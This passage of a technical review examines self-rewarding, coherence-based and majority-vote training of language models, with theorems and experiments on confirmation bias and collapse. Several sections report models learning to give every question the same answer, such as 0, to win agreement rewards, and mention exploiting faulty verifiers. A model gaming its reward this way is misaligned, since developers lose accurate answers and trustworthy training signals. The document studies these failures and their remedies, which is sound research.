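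Replacing some selected answers with those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, provides a more direct test. In three of four cases, the replacements made the initial training answers more accurate, and final accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. In the fourth case, they made the training answers less accurate, and final accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

The equations track only uncertainty, so a run in which uncertainty falls would count as successful even if accuracy also falls. In most cases, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.99, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was about +0.17. When that model judged its answers as only true or false, accuracy and uncertainty eventually fell together. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on confident wrong answers misled the model.

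### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted curves with a theorem about repeated rounds. In round t, the model generates n pairs of answers, and each answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Training then matches the difference in reward within each pair, while a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves. The paper's *policy condition number*, κ_t, is the model's coverage coefficient in that round.

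They prove that a single round can fail if the starting model is too uncertain. In the hardest case, the share of questions on which the new model gives its own top answer a probability of at most one half is at least about √(κ₀ ln|Π|/n). After T rounds, the share on which its top answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is, up to logarithmic factors, at most:

1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

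Here c is the lowest probability of any top answer in any round, and γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start.

Their definitions support a much weaker conclusion. Since c also covers the starting model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. If every top answer starts at probability 0.02 and none falls below that, both terms are about 7.1. With 10,000 pairs per round, the bracketed sum is 14.1 after one round, 8.9 after two and 7.5 after three, and it never falls below 7.1.

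Success in the theorem depends only on whether the final model is confident in the answer it favours, so confidence in a wrong answer also counts. An exact round raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. This never changes the order of the answers, so a wrong top answer stays on top. For 10,000 pairs, the theorem requires β of about 0.01 or less, which makes the exponent about 101 or more. At an exponent of 101, an answer only 10% more probable than its closest rival becomes about 15,000 times as probable after one exact round. With limited data, a different answer may take over.

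### Coherence across questions

So far, the score of an answer has depended on one question at a time. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, score the answers to many questions together. They define *coherence* as the log-probability of the whole set:

log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) + …

Each term is the log-probability of an answer given the earlier questions and answers. The negative of the sum is the number of bits needed to describe all the answers under the model, so the most coherent set of answers is the most compressible.

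Choosing answers together can give a different result from choosing them separately. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and another sauce for burgers and, independently, between ketchup and another sauce for fries. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, each by 35% to 30%. But only 17.5% of people choose both mustard and ketchup, so mayonnaise for both is the most coherent answer.

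Finding the most coherent set of answers is intractable, so Qiu and colleagues repeatedly pick a question and draw a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. They connect this procedure to simple bootstrapping, in which a model answers questions in sequence and sees its earlier answers. The connection is close only when the model samples from its ordinary distribution, and can fail when the search strongly favours coherent sets.

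Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that accounts for N labelled examples and penalises sets of answers that take many bits to describe. The bound is highest when the model used for the description is as close as possible to the true source of the answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice, but acknowledge that a method with the best lower bound can still perform worse than others in typical cases.

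The numerical guarantees can be weak. A related bound in the paper says that, with probability 1 − δ, accuracy is at least:

1 − √([4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)]/N)

L is the number of bits needed to describe all the correct answers. Suppose 1,000 questions have answers that take only 100 bits in total to describe. With 1,000 labels for questions drawn at random and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 36%. The labels alone would give the answers to about 63% of the questions, since some questions are drawn more than once.

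The experiments are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer sets of 100 GSM8K questions, using its own answers to some questions as examples for others, without changing its weights. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy peaked at 45.9% on average, but picking the best of 40 noisy rounds requires the correct answers and exaggerates the gain. On separate questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

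Sampling with only the latest examples sometimes caused the answers to collapse into a narrow pattern. Sampling half of the new answers with the initial examples reduced this problem.

In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately, but scoring each group together raised the probabilities of the honest solutions more. Related answers can therefore provide evidence that is missed when each answer is scored alone, though requested deception may be easier to detect than a model's ordinary mistakes.

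### Different predictions about failure

| Account | Main assumption | Predicted failure | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The gap in uncertainty drives learning at fixed rates | Progress stops when the gap reaches its limit | Uncertainty falls along with accuracy |
| Fu and colleagues | Every top answer keeps a minimum probability and a lead over its rivals | Too few samples leave the model unsure | The model becomes confident in a wrong answer |
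| Qiu and colleagues | The pretrained model is close to the source of correct answers | Unlabelled questions differ too much from the labelled data or outnumber the relevant labels | A wrong rule fits many questions |

A model that answers 0 to every question makes the differences clearer. Its uncertainty is zero, which is the best possible value in Sun and colleagues' equations. Its condition number is 1, the best possible in Fu and colleagues' theory. Coherence uses the pretrained model's probabilities, so the first few zeros take many bits, but after several zeros the pretrained model may assign a high probability to another. If the first three take 10, 5 and 2 bits and each later one takes 0.01, a hundred zeros take about 18 bits. A hundred correct answers at 1 bit each would take 100, so the zeros would be more coherent.

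Qiu and colleagues answer the general objection that false beliefs can be coherent by arguing that the pretrained model's knowledge makes many false sets of answers improbable. They leave open whether it is enough to single out the best set. Suppose a model gives a wrong rule a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, and then applies whichever rule it starts with to every question. Encoding the wrong rule's answers takes 0.7 bits and encoding the right rule's takes 1.7, however many questions there are, so adding unlabelled questions of the same kind would not make the right answers more probable than the wrong ones.

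*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning methods whose rewards come only from the model all strengthen the model's initial preferences, so the result depends on whether its initial confidence matches correctness. Developers could check this before training by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to right and wrong answers on a small labelled sample. They should repeat the check during training because, as the earlier example shows, the self-reward gap can start positive and become negative as the model sharpens.

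## Majority-vote labels and confirmation bias

A majority vote counts final answers instead of scoring whole solutions, so it can clearly favour an answer even when no single solution is very probable. Training on the vote makes solutions that end in that answer more probable. If the answer is wrong, the next vote is likely to favour it by a larger margin.

### Confirmation bias and similar failures

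Let p(a | x) be the probability that the model's solution to question x ends in answer a. Suppose the model supplies a wrong label â for x. Confirmation bias occurs if training on that label leaves p(â | x) higher than it would have been without the label. This definition applies to each question separately, so a model can show confirmation bias on some questions while its average accuracy rises.

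Sampling error alone can cause model collapse, even with no wrong labels, by making a correct solution rarer over several rounds of unfiltered training until it disappears. When a model exploits a faulty verifier, the wrong labels come from a fixed error outside the model, such as accepting any answer that contains "python". Majority voting has no such fixed error, because its labels change whenever the model changes.

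### An older problem in image classification

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2020) gives the classic account of confirmation bias in neural networks. A network that trains on its own predicted classes overfits to the wrong ones and becomes more confident in them, so the next set of pseudo-labels repeats the same mistakes. The training loss falls as the network fits the wrong labels, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

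They used soft labels and found two remedies effective. One was mixup, which trains the network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels, and the other was including a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. They also penalised the network for assigning most images to a single class.

Only some of this carries over to written solutions. Developers can mix questions with known answers into each batch, but they can't average two solutions to make a new one. Penalising a class that the model predicts too often works for images because developers know roughly how common each class should be, but they rarely know how often mathematics problems should have a given answer, such as 0.

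### When a vote is more accurate than one sample

When a question has two possible answers, majority voting improves accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time. The table gives the probability that the majority vote is right.

| Accuracy of one sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

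*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. If the model's accuracy differs from one half by γ, the probability that a vote of m samples misses the most probable answer is at most exp(−2mγ²). This bound is loose. For 25 samples at 60% accuracy, it is 61%, while the true probability is 15%. But the bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, whereas if the most probable answer is wrong, more samples make a wrong vote more likely.

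When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than each wrong answer. With enough samples, a model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven wrong ones 10% each will produce correct labels, but a model that gives the right answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 55% will produce wrong labels, even though its single answers are more accurate.

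Training on majority-vote labels can raise a model's average accuracy while removing its ability to answer some questions correctly. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time on 60% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 50%. If it learns to always give the answer that wins a large vote, its accuracy rises to 60%, because it is then always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. Before training, 32 attempts at any question would almost certainly have included a right answer, but after training, no number of attempts would produce one for the second group.

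### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on votes

Most of the evidence on majority-vote training comes from reinforcement learning, in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the vote and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) cites earlier work that fine-tuned models on solutions matching the vote and found improvements, typically after only one or a few rounds.

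On a single question, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the accepted solutions lead to the same model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* analyses reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous model. If each update reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one update, 83% after two and 93% after three. Its probability approaches 100% with further updates, and one ideal round of fine-tuning brings it to 100% directly.

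The paper's theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. A rising probability could still level off below 1, so the theorem's convergence rate also depends on how close each update comes to its optimum.

Fine-tuning keeps the same majority-vote labels for a whole round, while reinforcement learning usually takes a new vote after every update. Hundreds of updates with changing labels give a model many more chances to drift towards answers that win votes whether or not they are correct. The collapses described below may therefore take longer to appear in expert iteration, or may not appear within a few rounds. But repeated fine-tuning on votes can still reduce accuracy, as it did for the small vision-language model mentioned earlier.

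### One question with n possible answers

Developers often use *exploration* to try to prevent premature agreement. Exploration here means any part of the training objective that keeps probability spread over many answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong exploration must be to prevent collapse on a single question.

In the simplest version of their model, the reward for answer i is its probability pᵢ, which is the chance that another sample agrees with it. The average reward is S = Σ pⱼ², summed over all n answers. Each answer also has a score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training changes the scores continuously:

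dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

The first term raises the scores of answers whose probability is above S and lowers the others. The second term, exploration, pulls every probability towards 1/n with strength c.

Suppose one of ten answers has a probability of 28% and the other nine have 8% each. S is then 0.136, so the first term raises the leader's score at a rate of 0.28 × 0.144, or about 0.040. Exploration lowers it at a rate of 0.18c. The two rates balance at c = 0.224, so the leader's score rises if c is smaller and falls if c is larger.

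More generally, if one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two terms balance when:

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

This formula gives both boundaries. At M = 1/n, where all answers are equally likely, it gives c = 1/n. Below that value, any small lead grows. The product M(1 − M) is largest at M = 1/2, where c = n/(4(n − 1)), and above that value no leader can hold its position. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28, which separate three regimes:

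| Exploration, c | Stable outcomes with ten answers | Final probability of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | One answer dominates | 95% |
| 0.20 | One answer dominates, or all are equal | 76% if it starts above about 24%, otherwise 10% |
| 0.30 | All answers are equal | 10% |

The starting threshold in the middle row assumes that the other nine answers start equally likely. In this regime, the c needed for exploration is smallest early on. Stopping the leading answer's rise requires c above 0.14 if that answer starts at 15%, and above 0.27 if it starts at 40%.

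Hwang and Hwang prove these results for the agreement reward. Rewarding only the answers that match the majority vote gives the leading answer a larger advantage than the agreement reward does. With ten answers and votes of 16 samples, the boundaries become 0.36 and 0.77. They calculated these figures only for cases where one answer leads and the others are tied.

Raising the sampling temperature does not count as exploration, since it changes how quickly the model settles on one answer but not whether it does. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can work partly as exploration, but Hwang and Hwang estimate that its usual coefficient of 0.001 is far too small to prevent a collapse.

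Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter each. They started from a collapsed model and slowly increased the amount of exploration, c, under the agreement reward. The theory, corrected for groups of 16 samples, predicts that the model should stop favouring one letter at c = 0.243. In four runs, this happened at the predicted value or within one evaluation of it. When c was held fixed instead, the model recovered at values below the predicted one. Hwang and Hwang suggest that the parameters shared by all 64 questions may explain the difference, since most questions ended up with the same letter.

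### Why exploration cannot overturn a wrong majority

If a wrong answer starts at 50% and the right one at 30%, the right answer cannot overtake the wrong one. To do so, their probabilities would first have to be equal. The equation has the same form for every answer, so they would then stay equal. It also determines past probabilities from present ones, so they would have been equal from the start, which contradicts the starting values.

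This argument applies to any smooth rule that would work the same way if the answers swapped names. Exploration can therefore keep the right answer's probability at 20% or 30% instead of letting it vanish, but it cannot make the right answer the most likely one. Exploration strong enough to remove the wrong answer's lead completely also removes every other preference, so the model guesses at random.

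The equation describes the average effect of training. In a real run, a vote of eight samples may favour the runner-up by chance, and a few such votes early on could reverse a narrow lead. The reversal could just as easily help as harm, depending on which answer was ahead at the start.

An experiment with a different reward also suggests that training on a single question usually preserves the model's first preference. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes 25 runs, each on one MATH problem, that rewarded the model's confidence instead of agreement with a vote. In 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's greedy answer was right. In two, the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one, from right to wrong.

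### What exploration preserves in practice

Hwang and Hwang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 128 MATH problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each solution whose answer matched the majority vote earned a reward of 1. Some runs added a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient times −log(share of the eight solutions with that answer).

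Near collapse, a typical mixed group contains seven copies of the leading answer and one other. Agreement with the vote gives the leading answer an advantage of 1, while the rare answer's bonus is larger by the bonus coefficient times log 7. Rare answers therefore gain only if the coefficient is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51. In the experiments, the change occurred at a coefficient between 0.45 and 0.6.

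After 200 steps without the bonus, one answer made up at least 95% of the samples on 66% to 79% of the eligible problems. With a coefficient of 0.6, this happened on at most 2%. When Hwang and Hwang added the bonus after GRPO divided the rewards by their standard deviation, instead of before, the model still collapsed on 62% to 77% of problems. In a group with seven matching answers and one different answer, the division makes the reward for agreement about three times as strong but doesn't change a bonus added afterwards.

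The bonus prevented collapse but reduced the gain in single-attempt accuracy. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. A single attempt was right 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training.

The extra right answers are useful only if something can identify them. When a separate model that scores reasoning steps chose among 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model did better than both in the same test, reaching 60.3%. These results come from one model family and problems the researchers selected to include many where the majority answer was wrong.

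### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and solutions that matched the majority vote earned a reward. They tested the model on separate competition problems.

On all three problem sets, the majority-vote model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. On MATH and a collection of 919 older competition problems, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it matched the model trained with true answers at first. Its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final accuracy, and then fell sharply while the other model continued to improve. The majority-vote model's accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training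 continued for more than two passes through the data.

Agreement among the model's sampled answers jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Shafayat and colleagues argue that giving every question the same answer may be easier to learn than solving difficult problems.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports a similar rise and fall in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

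The number of training problems mattered more. Over 600 steps, the model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. With few problems, the model's samples probably soon agree on each one. All samples for a problem then earn the same reward, so they provide no further signal. With thousands of problems, the model keeps getting questions on which its samples still disagree, and a habit that produces agreement on every question earns more reward than learning a consistent answer to each one separately.

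The starting model also affected how long training lasted before it collapsed. In tests of seven models, those that collapsed later under majority voting tended to gain more from training with correct answers. The paper proposes using the time to collapse to choose which model to train. This test needs no correct answers and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

### The same answer to every question

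Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions also learned to give every question the same answer. Its accuracy improved, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer was always 0, so all its samples agreed and each earned the full reward.

The reasoning could still be sound, as in the earlier case of a model that worked out 142 and then answered 0. On a question about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then answered 0. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

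The single-question model cannot explain this. It predicts that the answer with an early lead will win, but 0 is very unlikely to have been the most common answer initially to a question about grams of sugar. The language model must have learned a general habit from many questions at once. This resembles exploiting a faulty verifier more than confirmation bias, because the vote rewarded an answer that the language model had not originally favoured.

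Other models that Rahman and colleagues trained also did badly with majority voting, except those with additional mathematical pretraining, which improved. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics got worse even as its reward rose.

### Agreement near one and accuracy at zero

Wang and colleagues describe a clearer case of confirmation bias. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and tested it on the same problems. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred solutions relative to rejected ones. The preferred solutions were those that matched the majority vote.

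Almost all the majority-vote labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples that agreed with the vote rose steadily towards one, while accuracy eventually fell from 0.8% to zero. The single-question model predicts both changes in this case. The run is good evidence that agreement can rise without correctness, but because accuracy started so low, it is weak evidence about how much accuracy a more capable language model might lose.

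Ordinary majority-vote training reduced the same model's accuracy by a larger amount on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, from 39.5% to 10.9%. A model of the same size with mathematical pretraining improved from 55.2% to 65.9% on those questions.

Training on wrong majority answers does not always harm performance on other questions. In one test from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems, yet accuracy on separate competition problems rose. This is possibly because the effects of wrong votes on different questions partly cancel out.

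### Stopping early and fixing the labels

The simplest remedy for a late collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on these was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the improvement. Early stopping still requires some true answers, and it does not correct wrong majority votes.

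A second remedy is to compute all the majority-vote labels from the starting model and keep them fixed. In Shafayat and colleagues' test on the 7-billion-parameter model, training with fixed labels was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. A model that answers 0 to every question is then rewarded only where the starting model already favoured 0, so this shortcut no longer works. However, a model that fits the fixed labels perfectly still learns their errors. One round of fine-tuning on accepted solutions also uses fixed labels, which is a reason to expect it to avoid this kind of collapse.

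### Discarding or discounting weak majorities

Developers can also train only on questions where a large majority of the model's answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the most common answer had the largest share of votes. The model kept improving over three passes through this subset and reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. Using true answers to select the easiest third also worked.

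Keeping only the questions where one answer wins a large share of the votes works if large majorities are usually right. This filter discards a question where the right answer leads with 35% of the votes, but keeps one where a wrong answer has 80%. It also removes many of the hard questions that a model might learn most from.

Wang and colleagues keep questions with weak majorities but reduce their influence. For these questions, their method gives more weight to pairs of solutions that the model already ranks in the same order as the label, which makes the updates smaller. With a 3-billion-parameter model, adding this adjustment to the method raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH500.

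They also store a model's solutions to a question the first time all its samples agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, training returns to the stored solutions. Without this step, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 56.3% on MATH500 instead of 58.4%. But the method also stores unanimous wrong answers, and training can then return to them even when a later vote is right. Neither change prevented the collapse on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot generally detect a wrong majority without outside information.

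### Using the reasoning as well as the answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reward agreement between a solution's reasoning and its final answer. After each step, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the final answers its samples reached. A solution receives a higher reward if its own answer is the most probable one from early on. They also add a bonus for less predictable steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH, compared with 51.8% when trained by reinforcement learning with true answers.

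A reward for consistency could discourage a model from deriving 68.4 and then writing 0, as long as another sample gives 68.4 as its final answer. If every sample ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare, so the reward is at its maximum.

Rahman and colleagues instead changed the model before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 43,500 mathematics problems with written reasoning that led to correct answers. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy on new problems, but it did not when the fine-tuning used only the final solutions to the same problems. The gains were largest when the model had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Both steps supply outside information before majority-vote training, so they reduce the number of wrong majorities at the start but do not correct those that remain.

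### Checking answers with tools

Weighting votes by evidence of their correctness can keep a wrong majority from winning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) uses a second language model to turn each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution receives extra votes.

Suppose 30 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and 12 give the right one. The wrong answer wins an ordinary vote. If the check confirms all 12 right solutions but only 3 of the 30 wrong ones, and each confirmed solution counts as five votes instead of one, the right answer wins 60 to 42.

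Liao and colleagues trained models separately on the questions of each benchmark. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were right.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary vote | Vote with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AMC | 28.6 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
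| Llama 3.2 3B, AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 17.1 |

The gains on AMC and MATH-500 are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, but the first model's gain on AIME 2024 is more than twice that variation. Within MATH-500, the checks added 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest. This is the expected pattern if the checks help mainly by overturning wrong majorities, which Liao and colleagues found to be much more common on difficult benchmarks.

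Like any filter, the checks cannot help if none of the samples contains the right answer. Because each program follows the solution it tests, it can catch an arithmetic error but may repeat a misreading of the problem. If many solutions share the same misreading, their programs may confirm the same wrong answer and give it extra votes.

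## Whether wrong labels add up across questions

If each question is considered separately, majority-vote training can only strengthen the answer that already leads. The bound Wang and colleagues prove on a model's loss therefore includes a term equal to the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong. If that share is 40%, the term is 0.40, no matter how many questions the model trains on.

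Yet models trained on majority votes learn to solve some questions whose majority was wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang trained a 4-billion-parameter model on majority votes for 20 steps of reinforcement learning and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority of 64 samples was wrong on 66 problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those (19.7%). When they compared two sets of samples from the trained model, only 7.3% of wrong majorities became right by chance. The counts are small, but under the single-question account, training could not correct a wrong majority at all. The training set contained one of the 134 problems and close matches to two others, and excluding these hardly changed the result.

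### How little a label affects its own question

All questions share the model's parameters, so training on one changes the answers to the rest. Wilson and colleagues measured this on eight questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient did.

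In a large batch, most of the change in a question's output therefore comes from the other questions. The question's own gradient accounted for 0.2% to 0.8% of the change with 64 questions per batch, depending on the model, and 3% to 30% with eight.

In the first training batch of the 4-billion-parameter model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but some correct samples. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update made correct answers more probable on 82% of these questions. The part of the update that came from the other questions in the batch raised the probability of correct answers on each of these questions almost exactly as much as it would have with true labels.

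A wrong label therefore affects training mainly through what it adds to the batch's total update. *Error coherence* is the degree to which wrong labels on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. If they push in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the correct labels reinforce each other.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G be the update that true labels would give and G_mv the update from majority votes on the same samples. Any such pair can be written as:

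G_mv = (1 − β)G + E

E is perpendicular to G. The *shrinkage* β is the fraction of the true-label update that majority voting loses, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The *misdirection* R is the length of E divided by the length of G. It turns the update by an angle whose tangent is R/(1 − β).

The size of R depends on how vectors add. The squared length of a sum is the sum of the squared lengths plus the dot products of all pairs. For B vectors with root-mean-square length s and average alignment ρ (roughly the average cosine between pairs), this gives:

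squared length of the sum = B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

If ρ is zero, the length of the sum grows as √B, as in a random walk. If ρ is positive, the length grows roughly as √B at first, then in proportion to B once there are more than about 1/ρ vectors.

The true-label update is a sum of B vectors, one per question, with length s_g and alignment ρ_g. Where the majority is right, both kinds of label give the same gradient, so only the εB questions with a wrong majority contribute to E. If their contributions have length s_e and alignment ρ_e, dividing one sum by the other gives:

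R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Suppose 40% of the majority labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Questions per batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Misdirection if errors are as aligned as the true signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 |

With 256 questions and no shrinkage, unrelated errors turn the update by about 14 degrees and aligned errors by about 24. Larger batches remove the turn from unrelated errors but not the turn from aligned ones, which has a floor of ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g). This formula follows from vector addition, so whether majority voting works depends on the alignments that occur in real models.

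### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled solution, which let them calculate the update under any reward from the same samples. Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared updates across them:

c = X/√(YZ)

X is the cosine between a majority-vote update on one half and a true-label update on the other. Y is the cosine between the two true-label updates, and Z is the cosine between the two majority-vote updates. The ratio c = X/√(YZ) removes the effect of a limited number of questions, so it estimates the cosine for an unlimited batch. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

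| Model | True labels against true labels (Y) | Majority votes against true labels (X) | c, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

Majority-vote gradients aligned with true-label gradients about as well as true-label gradients aligned with each other. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models, whose intervals allow an angle of about 20 degrees between the two kinds of gradient. On Qwen3 4B, the average alignment of true-label gradients was 0.022 for questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The alignment of the majority-vote errors was at most 0.0004, no higher than for a random reward.

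These comparisons leave out questions on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, because true labels then provide no gradient. On Qwen3 4B, 164 of 256 questions remained. But a majority vote can still reward a wrong answer when every sample is wrong. Including all 256 questions raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, which corresponds to an increase in the angle from about 22 to 28 degrees. The estimate for an unlimited batch barely changed, at 0.985, so these extra errors also appear to be mostly unrelated across questions. They still add considerable noise in a batch of ordinary size.

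Part of the shared direction may also come from learning to format answers, which has little to do with correct labels. Both rewards are zero for a solution without a readable final answer, so training on either one favors readable answers. In the run with true labels, the share of readable answers rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. The experiments did not include a control run that rewarded only the format, which would have shown how much this contributed.

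An experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained a model on one problem at a time, using six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Two other problems still went from wrong to right. There were no correct labels to offset the wrong ones, so some more general change must have helped. The reward was the model's confidence, so the results might differ with majority voting.

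### Random flips and flips by a shared rule

Independent random errors should not change the direction of the expected update. If each true reward is flipped with probability ε, the average reward is 1 − ε for a right answer and ε for a wrong one. The difference between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε, and only differences between samples of the same question affect the update. Flipping 30% of the rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 40% of its original size.

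Wilson and colleagues compared flipping rewards at random with flipping them for the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones. The second method therefore favoured short wrong solutions on every question. The table gives c for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

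When the shared rule flipped 30% of rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the true update. The rule also lowered c on the other four models.

Several other rewards fell short of majority voting, which had a c of 0.997 on this model:

- Rewarding the answer of a randomly chosen sample gave 0.961, because this favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is already right.
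- A learned reward model gave 0.982.
- Rewarding confidence, after correcting for solution length, gave 0.969, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models.
- Rewarding length alone gave −0.415.

These results depend on the size of the errors and how much of them lies at right angles to the true update, as well as on their coherence. The reward model's errors had an alignment of 0.054, higher than the 0.042 to 0.048 for flips by the shared rule, yet its update stayed much closer to the true one.

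With majority voting, rewards are also wrong less often than labels. Even when the majority answer is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a run in which only 37% of majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of rewards were.

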